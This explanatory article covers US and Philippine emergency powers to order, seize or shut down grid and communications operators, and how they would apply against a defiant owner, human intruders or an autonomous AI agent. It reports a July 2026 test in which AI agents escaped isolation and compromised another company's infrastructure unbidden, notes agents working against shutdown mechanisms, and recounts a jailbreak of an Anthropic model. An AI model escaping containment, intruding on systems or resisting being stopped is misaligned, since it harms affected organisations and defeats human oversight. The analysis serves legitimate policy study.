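# State emergency powers to seize, shut down or take over infrastructure operators

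## What it means to remove a hub's controller

State emergency powers over infrastructure let a government command, disconnect, seize or replace the companies and public bodies that run power grids, communications networks, banks and similar services. Some of these powers take up pages of statute, while others are very short. For example, Article XII, section 17 of the Philippine Constitution, quoted in De Leon (2020), is a single sentence that lets the state "temporarily take over or direct the operation" of a private utility in a national emergency.

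The United States built up its emergency powers piecemeal. During the First World War, the War Industries Board, which coordinated military purchasing, asked Congress to let the president centralize control of electric infrastructure, but Congress did not pass the bill (Klass and Owen, 2026, *The President and the Power Grid*). Congress later enacted emergency powers over communications in 1934 and electricity in 1935, and in 2015 it added a power for attacks on the grid.

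All of these powers act on a company or public body that the government can locate and notify. This is usually enough, because the people whose conduct the government wants to change are the organization's own managers. It is less clear what the powers achieve when someone else, or software, is running the facility.

### Why a hub gives power

A hub is a facility or network that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. Examples include a grid control center and an internet exchange, the site where separate networks hand traffic to each other. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why networks tend to develop hubs. In most large networks, a few nodes have far more ties to other nodes than the rest do. Newcomers are slightly more likely to attach to a node that already has many ties, a service gains value as more people use it, and central nodes learn more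 than others do, which draws in further users. Once a hub is established, a rival with a better service still has to persuade a large number of users to move at the same time.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT data to trace how terrorist groups were funded, and in 2012, as Lawfare recounts, the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

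Their theory is about states coercing other states, and it holds that a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions before it can use either power. They argue that, on the internet, Washington could oblige companies to hand over information but had no institutions for demanding that companies cut another country out. An intruder needs neither jurisdiction nor such institutions, only working credentials.

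Whoever holds a physical hub, such as a grid control center, can also deliberately run it badly. The theory, built on finance and data, leaves this danger aside. *CIP-002-8* (2024), a security standard from NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, sorts control systems by the harm that their "loss, compromise, or misuse" could do. Anyone planning to remove a controller should consider all three, because switching off a misused control center stops the misuse but also means losing the center.

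### Owner, operator and controller

People usually don't need to distinguish between a hub's owner, operator and controller. The owner holds title to the hub. The operator is the firm or public body legally responsible for running it. The controller is whoever or whatever actually decides what the hub does.

A bank's owner, operator and controller can be different parties. Shareholders own the bank, the licensed company operates it, and directors and senior managers decide what it does. If a court puts an outside administrator in charge, control changes hands but the shareholders keep their shares. A thief who obtains the credentials for the payments system also gains control over payments, though no document records the change.

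Power grids routinely have separate owners and operators. In much of the United States, a regional transmission organization operates the transmission grid, according to *RTO in America*, by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). These organizations own neither power plants nor transmission lines, according to PJM (2024), which is one of them. The system operators work at the consoles, and an older NERC glossary calls them the "airplane pilots of the electricity grids".

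On March 19, 2026, FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) accepted a new definition of "control center", which NERC had proposed because the industry was confusing "control" with "authority". A company that owns transmission lines now counts as having a control center, whatever its formal role, if it can control equipment at two or more sites in real time through SCADA, the software utilities use to monitor and switch equipment remotely.

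A network can also be split lawfully. SWIFT is owned by its member institutions and runs its own network, but governments made the decision to disconnect Iranian banks from it in 2012.

Sometimes a state does not know who controls a hub, or who could. The National Grid Corporation of the Philippines (NGCP), a private consortium 40% owned by the State Grid Corporation of China, runs the Philippine transmission grid. In 2019 the energy secretary, Alfonso Cusi, said that China could "potentially" shut the grid down remotely. NGCP's spokesperson denied this, saying there was no red button to press and pointing to the grid's more than 200 substations (Philstar, *NGCP: China can't remotely shut off Philippine power grid*, 2019). Cusi replied that the company would not let the state's own transmission corporation inspect its control centers (BusinessWorld, *Energy chief slams NGCP for refusing inspection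 of control center*). Only an inspection of the systems could have settled the matter, since neither the 40% stake nor the company's denial shows whether China had remote access. The worry returned to the Philippine press in October 2026, when *Jing row revives Chinese grid fears* (Oliquino, 2026) reported on a quarrel over the Chinese ambassador.

An unauthorized controller has no legal right to control the hub. It may be a firm that keeps running the hub in defiance of the state, a human intruder, or an automated system.

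### Five things a state can do

Governments have five kinds of act available:

1. Order the operator: the state issues an emergency order, a binding instruction to an operator that stays in place.
2. Close the facility: the state stops the hub from working, wholly or in part, so that nobody runs what has stopped.
3. Take possession: in a seizure the state holds and directs the business or its assets, without necessarily owning them.
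4. Replace the managers or owners: in administration a court-appointed or state-appointed manager takes the directors' place, and in nationalization ownership itself passes to the state.
5. Evict an intruder: technicians remove the intruder from systems that go on working under their lawful operator.

Legal texts often list several of these together. The Philippine sentence covers both taking over a utility and directing it. Section 706 of the US Communications Act, quoted in Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* (2024), lets the president close a wire communication facility or separately authorize its "use or control" by a government department. A telephone exchange under government control, unlike a closed one, may still carry all its calls.

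Orders are the mildest of the five but can still be far-reaching. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes section 202(c) of that act as giving the Department of Energy discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the US electricity system operates. On January 24, 2026, the department made modest use of this power by letting the Texas grid operator deploy backup generation at data centers during a winter storm (*Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid*, 2026).

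An order to restrict a service can also end up closing it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez uses this case to argue that stopping a system is a legal and institutional practice, which the image of a "kill switch" obscures. The government was dealing with a known company, which objected but complied. Even so, the order's effect depended on how the company's access controls worked.

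### The parts of a power

An emergency power has seven parts, whichever action it permits. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added through the *FAST Act* (2015), is a convenient example. The details of enforcement and review are in the Energy Department's rules, *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), published in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations).

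| Part | Meaning | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The fact or declaration that must exist before anyone may use the power | The president's written determination that a grid security emergency exists |
| Addressee | The person or body that the order binds and on whom penalties fall | Any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure, and the bodies responsible for grid reliability |
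| Permitted act | What the state may do | Order emergency measures that the energy secretary judges necessary to protect or restore reliability |
| Time limit | When the power lapses | 15 days, renewable for up to 15 more each time the president makes a fresh determination |
| Compensation | Who bears the cost | FERC sets up a way to recover substantial, prudent costs that rates and market prices cannot cover |
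| Penalty | What follows disobedience | Action under whatever enforcement authority the secretary already has |
| Review | Who can reconsider or overturn the order | The secretary, on a request for reconsideration or rehearing, and then the courts |

The wording of the trigger determines which controllers the power can reach. A grid security emergency is the occurrence or imminent danger of one of a few listed events, together with significant harm to reliability. The listed events are a solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse, a direct physical attack and a "malicious act using electronic communication". Human hackers easily fit the last of these, but a utility that merely refuses to cooperate does not obviously fit any of them. The definition leaves open whether software that nobody directs can commit a "malicious" act. A president who needed to act quickly would presumably decide that it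 can and leave any dispute to the courts afterwards. Section 706 avoids this difficulty because its triggers are vague. They include a "state of public peril", which, as Brookings points out, the act does not define.

Compensation also varies. According to the abstract of De Leon's article, Philippine courts treat a takeover under section 17 as police power, for which the state owes the owner nothing. Section 215A gives a utility a way to recover its costs. Costs can be large even when the state seizes nothing. Klass and Owen report that Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, lost $135 million between late May and the end of December 2025 on a coal plant that a section 202(c) order kept from retiring.

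Perez divides stopping differently, into the technical means of interruption, the authority to use them, the evidence that justifies using them, and whose knowledge counts. Authority and evidence fit the table fairly easily, but the technical means are missing from it. A government can therefore satisfy all seven parts and still have nobody who can reach the controls.

### One control center, three controllers

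Take a regional electricity control center. Its staff balance generation against demand for several million people and switch high-voltage lines remotely. If it balances 3,000 megawatts or more of generation in one interconnected grid, NERC's standard puts its control systems in the highest of three impact categories. Now suppose that the center has an unauthorized controller:

- Version A: the owner, which also operates the center, defies the state. It refuses a lawful order, and the staff do as the owner tells them.
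- Version B: human intruders hold the center's credentials and send commands that the equipment accepts as genuine. The operator wants them gone.
- Version C: an automated agent, meaning software that plans and acts by itself, holds the credentials, and no person directs it. Here too the operator wants it gone.

In version A the controller has a name, assets and employees, so the government can direct every legal act at someone. The hard part is running the center afterwards if the staff stay loyal to the controller or walk out. In version B the government can deliver an order to the operator within minutes but gains nothing, because the operator is already on its side and has lost the controls. Police can arrest the intruders if they are within reach. In version C there are no human intruders to arrest, and it is also unclear how an order could bind software. Versions B and C may look identical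 from the control room for some time.

The grid already uses automation. NERC's standard covers schemes that disconnect 300 megawatts or more of customer demand without a human operator starting them, but these follow a narrow, fixed rule. A closer precedent for version C comes from July 2026. During an internal test at the AI developer OpenAI, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, although no person had told them to. Hugging Face is not a power grid, and its security team stopped the intrusion. Perez is concerned about agents that can model the mechanism meant to halt them and work against it, which no earlier machine could do.

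### The stages of removal

Removal time runs from the first detectable sign of an unauthorized controller until that controller loses control of the hub, so it includes any days when warnings were overlooked. Removal has five stages, and their total length is calculated separately.

- Detect: somebody notices that the hub is doing what its lawful operator did not intend.
- Identify: investigators establish who or what is responsible.
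- Decide: an official with authority finds that the trigger exists and chooses an act.
- Deliver the order: the instruction reaches the people who must act on it.
- Carry it out: those people take the controls away.

Under section 215A, the decision alone involves several bodies. Once the president's determination arrives, an internal council at the Energy Department meets at least once and sends recommendations to the secretary. The department also consults the industry, other agencies and the governments of Canada and Mexico as far as the urgency allows. The secretary may drop the standard procedure if the emergency calls for it. The department then sends the order by the fastest available channel, normally through the industry's existing coordinating bodies, and may require each company to detail what it did to comply.

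The stages can also happen out of order. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A firm can defend its own systems this way, but a government may not be able to if the trigger for its emergency powers depends on who is acting or on whether the act was malicious.

Restoring service is a further stage, which begins when the controller has lost control and may last much longer than the removal. Until the usual controls are safe to use again, staff need to keep the center in fallback operation, running it by hand or on separate systems. Lawmakers have given this stage little thought, at least for AI. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when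 operation may resume.

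## Emergency orders that leave the operator in place

An emergency order leaves the operator's directors and staff in their posts, whereas after a seizure the government has to make sure that somebody runs the business. Orders therefore cost the state much less, because it needs no engineers of its own, but it can act only through the operator's people and equipment.

The broadest American powers to issue emergency orders while leaving the operator in place are in the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the Federal Power Act. In 2026, during disputes with Anthropic, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and later used export-control law.

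### What the Defense Production Act compels

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry for national defense. Its main powers of compulsion are in Title I, which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Title I lets the government require a company to perform a designated contract before all its other work. Agencies do this routinely in defense procurement, including for software. Title I also gives the president wider powers to require any capable company to accept a contract, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate. The government used these wider powers during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. The Trump and Biden administrations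 used them during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits.

Commerce Department regulations allow officials to use an allocation to direct a company to stop or reduce production of an item, to leave certain materials or facilities unused, or to divert them from one purpose to another. On paper, officials could therefore use Title I to partly close a company's operations as well as to compel deliveries. But the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whom Rozenshtein cites.

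Under the same regulations, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. It ordinarily has ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject an order, depending on the order's rating. That timetable suits military manufacturing better than an emergency in which an intruder is misusing a control center.

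Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large utility. The prison term is more of a deterrent, and so is the government's right to seek an injunction, because anyone who violates one risks punishment for contempt of court. The Act also protects companies that comply, because customers cannot collect damages for deliveries delayed by a priority order.

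Title VII of the Act lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony to administer or enforce the Act. President Biden relied on it in an executive order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training runs, their safety tests and the protection of their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A similar inspection power would have been useful in the Philippine grid dispute of 2019. It helps officials find out who controls a hub, but it does not transfer control.

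Title II of the original Act went further, letting the president requisition equipment, supplies and the facilities needed to make or operate them, if the need was immediate and every other way of obtaining them on fair terms had failed. The government had to pay the owner just compensation. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953, a year after President Truman seized the country's steel mills without relying on it.

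Nothing in the present Act replaces that title. The Act's history suggests that the power to allocate "facilities" does not include handing a control center to someone else, though a government lawyer might argue that it does. Congress treated the taking of property as a separate power, attached conditions and compensation to it, and then let it end. Under the remaining provisions, the president can tell a company what to deliver, to whom and in what order. Officers who refuse can be prosecuted, but the Act gives the president no general power to remove them.

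### A short extension and a proposed rewrite

Most of the Act's powers expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews them. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law moved that date from September 30, 2026, to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and the president signed it on September 2, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026).

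On December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act was six days from expiring. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* on November 30 that the most likely outcome was another stopgap funding bill, lasting until February or March. On December 3, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward passing one together with the annual defense policy bill, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Any such package would need its own clause to extend the Act, because continued funding for agencies does not by itself change the Act's expiration date.

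In the meantime, the administration has mainly used the Act to spend money. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies that expand production. The Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for refineries on October 8 (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces the money to a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025, and lists $42 million for a gas pipeline into New York and up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants. Firms that want the money have no reason to resist, so these projects provide little evidence of how the Act would work against an unwilling operator.

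The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would rewrite the Act and extend it to September 30, 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. Nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The bill would raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also require that an order be "necessary" to national defense, whereas the current test is "necessary or appropriate". It would limit control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, which the president could extend by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress.

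The bill's most important and least clear change would require the president to use the powers to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill puts this condition in a subsection that now restricts only one use of Title I, controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market. An order to a single operator might therefore escape the condition, although the Congressional Research Service reads it as a limit on all of Title I. Even if the condition did cover such an order, presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

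The rewrite would move the loans and subsidies now in Title III to the vacant Title II, without bringing back requisition.

### Orders to the power grid

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is older than the Defense Production Act and far easier to use on a power grid. It applies during a war, or whenever the Department of Energy finds an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, by a shortage of electricity, power plants, lines, fuel or water, or by "other causes". The energy secretary can make that finding without the president, notice or a hearing. The secretary may require temporary connections between facilities, and whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency.

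An order that might make a company break an environmental law expires after 90 days at most. The department may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. A company that breaks the environmental law by obeying the order is not liable for doing so.

Officials once used this power mainly in short crises. In December 2000 the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, ordered power companies to keep selling to California's grid operator when they feared it would not pay them. After the blackout of August 2003 the Energy Department ordered the use of an undersea cable between Connecticut and Long Island that a permit dispute had kept idle. In both cases the equipment already existed and its owners knew how to run it, so the government only had to order them to do so.

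In 2025 the department began using section 202(c) to stop power plants from closing. On May 23 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Consumers Energy's J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to remain available, about a week before it was due to shut. A week later he did the same for two oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania. The department renewed both orders as they expired. In December it issued new ones for coal units in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado, and the policy continued into 2026.

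Opponents, including Michigan's attorney general, argue that there was no emergency. The plants' owners had planned the closures years ahead, and grid operators had prepared for them. The department answers that demand is growing while plants that can run at any hour are closing, which leaves whole regions at risk of blackouts.

The disagreement is partly about whether a foreseen shortage can be an emergency. The wording supports the department, since the section requires a rise in demand to be "sudden" but does not require this of a shortage. But the section allows only "temporary" measures, and an order that the department renews every 90 days starts to look like a permanent ban on closing. If courts accept the department's reading, the definition of an emergency will be so broad that a real crisis over control of a hub would almost certainly meet it.

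The Colorado order also shows the limits of ordering an operator to act. A valve had failed at the coal unit, Craig Unit 1, about ten days before the order arrived, and the unit was not running. The government knew who the owners were and had them within its reach, but they had to repair the unit before they could comply.

Section 215A is harder to invoke, because the energy secretary has to wait for the president's written determination. No president made one between the section's enactment in 2015 and the end of 2025. The Energy Department has therefore never used the consultation procedure it adopted in 2018 during a real attack, and nobody knows how many hours the consultation would take.

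| | Defense Production Act, Title I | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A finding that the order is necessary or appropriate to national defense | War, or an electricity emergency | A grid security emergency |
| Who decides | The president, or an agency acting for the president | The energy secretary | The president, then the energy secretary |
| Time limit | None on a single order, but the Act itself expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law | 15 days, renewable |
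| Record | Routine for procurement, rare for allocation | Frequent, and since 2025 used to keep plants open | No use through 2025 |

Where officials have used either electricity power at all, they have used it to keep electricity flowing. It is less certain that either power would let them cut off a data center.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use Title I of the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which then supplied the department with its AI model Claude. The company's contract ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to agree.

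Anthropic was relying on a contract and there was no order for it to disobey, so it was not an unauthorized controller. The episode is still the clearest recent test of how far Title I might extend, because the government wanted more than faster delivery of a product already on sale.

Rozenshtein separates two demands the Pentagon might have made. The milder one was for the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the service, that it sold an unrestricted Claude to nobody, and that the Act does not clearly oblige a company to supply something it does not make. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency think the Act does impose that obligation, but Baker thinks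 Congress would have had to say so plainly. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favors the government.

The stronger demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards, looks much more like an order for a new product. Rozenshtein compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The government would have had a better case against Anthropic, because the FBI relied on a procedural statute, while the Defense Production Act explicitly grants a power to compel. But an order to retrain Claude would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's choices about how its model behaves are protected speech.

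The distinction between ordering a company to do its usual work and ordering one to build something new matters well beyond AI. Officials can fairly easily order a grid company to run its control center as usual. They would have a weaker legal case for ordering its software supplier to build a new remote override, and in an emergency they would also have to wait for the supplier to write it.

According to Charlie Bullock, another lawyer Rozenshtein quotes, Anthropic would most likely have responded to an order by complying under protest and asking a court to suspend it, which courts can sometimes do within days. Baker says an agency may get what it wants merely by having a power available, but in this case the threat did not work. Within one month, the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as too important to be allowed to refuse and then designated it a supply-chain risk, a step meant to keep a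 supplier considered dangerous out of defense work.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

The second dispute led to an actual order, which Anthropic received in a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12, 2026. By the company's account, the order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States, and even if they worked for Anthropic. Within hours, the company withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

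David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's reasons. He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the result could make a cyberweapon usable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

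Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known about them before the release of Fable 5 and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models, which strengthened suspicions that it was singling Anthropic out. Hegseth did not ease those suspicions when he said that the episode proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

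The Commerce Department did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under that act, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never sent one covering every foreigner in the world.

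Whether the law stretches that far depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- The model's weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But ordinary users never receive them, since the model runs on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. It might even lock out researchers whom the company needed to repair the flaw.
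- Some of the model's answers might count as exports, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and these include tools for cyberattacks.
- Remote use of the model is the most doubtful candidate. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on American servers, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to some remote use.

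To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government therefore also had to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. This was what the two sides disagreed about. The secrecy of the letter made the government's case hard to assess. The government's failure to act against similar models made its case less convincing, but did not prove that the jailbreak was harmless.

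Whatever its legal merits, the order worked quickly, and Anthropic withdrew the models within a few hours of the letter. Officials knew whom to write to, and Anthropic ran the models on systems it controlled, so it could stop serving them without taking anything back from its customers. Those few hours do not include the time it took to discover the jailbreak, ask the company for a fix and decide what to do after it refused.

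### Orders against the three controllers

The power companies of 2000 and Anthropic in June 2026 disliked their orders but obeyed them because each wanted to stay in business under the same government. In version A of the captured control center, the owner has already refused one lawful order, and an owner who no longer cares about staying in business under that government can just as easily ignore another. An order still looks more natural in version A than in the other two versions, because the state knows whom to address.

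If a control center defies an order, the state may do better to give orders to others. Section 202(c) covers generation as well as transmission, so the energy secretary could tell the region's power plants directly what to produce. The plants would then need someone else to coordinate them minute by minute. Such an order could reduce the control center's power but not remove it, because the owner's staff could still switch the lines they control remotely.

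In version B, where human intruders hold the credentials, an order to the operator achieves nothing. Orders under Section 215A would not take the credentials away from the intruders, but they could still help in a limited way because they can also bind other companies connected to the grid. The energy secretary could require neighboring utilities to cut their data links to the captured center and prepare to supply its customers, even at a loss. The section's cost recovery would give those utilities one less reason to hesitate.

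In version C, where an automated agent holds the credentials, the best recipient of an emergency order may be a company with no connection to the grid. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the model's developer could cut off its access, and the June directive shows that a developer can withdraw a model from all its users within hours. But investigators would first have to identify the model behind the commands. Cutting off access would also work only if the agent depended on the developer's servers, because it would not stop a copy of the weights running elsewhere. And if the developer could not tell the agent's account from the others, it would have to shut out all users, as Anthropic did. Those users might include engineers who were using the same model to help them recover the control center.

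## Section 706 and the US president's power over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 goes further than the orders described so far because it lets the president close communications facilities or take them over. Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'* (2026) reported on December 1 that David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, had warned that President Trump's emergency powers over communications were broad enough that "he could take over the internet". Whether Frum is right depends largely on words that Congress wrote for telegraphs, telephones and radio stations.

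### What each subsection allows

The text appears as section 606 in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, under the heading "War powers of President".

While the United States is engaged in a war, subsection (a) allows the president to direct telephone companies and other carriers to put messages essential to national defense ahead of others. Carriers that comply are not liable for favoring those messages.

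Subsection (b) forbids anyone to obstruct interstate or foreign communication during a war by physical force or the threat of it, and lets the president use the armed forces to prevent such obstruction. It covers a saboteur who cuts a cable, but is of little help against hackers or malicious software, which can disable the equipment at the end of the cable without physical force. The subsection also preserves two provisions of the Clayton Act of 1914 that protect organized labor, which suggests that Congress did not want presidents to treat an ordinary strike as obstruction.

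Subsections (c) and (d) allow the president to close or take over communications facilities. Both refer to the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone service.

| | Subsection (c): radio | Subsection (d): wire |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or acts to preserve US neutrality | The president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States |
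| FCC rules | The president may suspend or amend them for stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation | The president may suspend or amend them for wire facilities |
| Closing | Any radio station, and some devices usable for navigation, including removal of their equipment | Any facility or station for wire communication, including removal of its equipment |
| Government use or control | By any department, with just compensation | By any department, with just compensation |
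| End | No fixed date | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress so resolves |

In both cases the president must also judge the step necessary for national security or defense, but the required proclamations differ greatly. A president could close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency over an earthquake or a criminal cyberattack, but could close a telephone exchange only after proclaiming at least a threat of war.

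Congress can end the wire powers early by concurrent resolution, but this right may be unenforceable. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president for signature, and the Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) casts doubt on whether ending the powers this way is constitutional.

Under subsection (e), the president decides what the government owes for using or controlling a facility. An owner who finds the sum too low receives 75% of it and may sue for more. The section provides this compensation only for "use or control", so a company whose network the president closed without using it would need another basis for a claim, such as the Constitution's protection of property. Closing a network may therefore cost the government less than running it, even though closure does more harm to the people who depend on it.

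Under subsection (h), anyone who willfully disobeys an order under Section 706 faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000. If the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the maximum rises to $20,000 and 20 years. A large carrier could ignore the fines, but 20 years in prison might deter managers who were holding a network on behalf of a foreign state.

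Executive Order 13618 delegates most of the president's Section 706 powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, once the president has made the necessary proclamation and findings. The FCC also has a Defense Commissioner, who takes over the commission's duties in certain emergencies. It appointed its chairman, Brendan Carr, to that role in 2025.

### From the Navy's radio stations to secret draft orders

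The radio powers are older than the 1934 act. During the First World War, President Wilson used the Radio Act of 1912 to put all radio stations under the Navy, according to the legal scholar David Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (2013). Congress separately let Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph systems in 1918, but only for the duration of the war. The 1934 act then gave presidents emergency control of radio but no matching power over wires.

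Congress added the powers over wire communications after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), dated eleven days after the attack, gives the reasons. The military might need to close or use some facilities "without any delay whatsoever", and negotiating contracts would take too long. The country had several thousand independent telephone companies, and businesses that were not carriers owned thousands of miles of wire. The committee was concerned more about delay in particular cases than about defiance. It did not doubt that the large companies would cooperate, and it said that no agency planned to take over communications in general.

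President Roosevelt had already used the radio powers when the amendment became law in January 1942. His order of December 10, 1941, let a Defense Communications Board allocate radio frequencies and stations for military use. According to Opderbeck's *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012), the order allowed the government to take over or close a station only when essential to national defense and the successful conduct of the war. President Truman revoked the order in February 1947. In 1951, Congress widened subsection (c) to cover devices whose signals an enemy could use for navigation.

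This history contradicts the frequent claim, repeated in Jurist's *No Congressional Approval Needed*, that no president has ever invoked the section. But the United States has had no nationwide closure or seizure under it in recent decades, so the wartime record is weak evidence of how quickly the operators of a modern network would comply.

Presidents have nevertheless kept the powers ready. Presidential emergency action documents are orders and proclamations that officials draft in advance for a president to sign in a catastrophe. The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Inventory for FOIA Request 2015-0067-F* lists 52 folders on them, totaling about 6,812 pages. The library withheld almost all the substantive material, but the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, concluded from the rest that at least one document under review in the Bush years was designed to implement section 706.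 Such a draft could shorten the decision to the time a president needs to read and sign it. Because its wording is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the communications system it would cover.

### The "internet kill switch" debate of 2010

Bills that would have given the president new powers revived public debate about Section 706. In April 2009, Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe proposed letting the president declare a "cybersecurity emergency" and shut down internet traffic to and from compromised critical infrastructure. Opderbeck pointed out in a 2012 article that the proposal included no time limit and no review by Congress or the courts. Critics called it an internet kill switch, and a revised version in March 2010 softened it.

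Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a rival bill, S. 3480, that June. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that it too would let the government limit or shut down traffic on private systems, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010).

The sponsors answered that the president already had a much cruder power. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) described section 706 as giving the president "nearly unchecked authority" over wire communications. Under S. 3480, emergency measures would last 30 days at a time and need Congress's approval after 120 days. They would have to be the least disruptive feasible, and the government could not use them to take over infrastructure. In a statement to the committee, *S. 3480, The Protecting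 Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, Lieberman compared the bill to a scalpel and section 706 to a sledgehammer, though he said only that the president could "arguably" shut down much of the nation's communications.

The committee's December 2010 report to the U.S. Senate removed the qualifier "arguably" and stated that section 706 lets the president take over wire communications and, if the president chooses, shut a network down. The committee doubted that the president could take smaller steps, like ordering a carrier to block one piece of malicious traffic or directing a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant, to protect its own systems.

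The sponsors had a reason to read section 706 broadly, because a broader existing power made their bill look more like a restraint. Their reading still shows what influential senators believed, and an official of the Department of Homeland Security had testified that the government might rely on the section during a cyberattack. No court has endorsed their reading. S. 3480 did not become law. The gap the committee identified remained open until 2015, when section 215A of the Federal Power Act closed part of it for the electricity grid.

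### Does "wire communication" include the internet?

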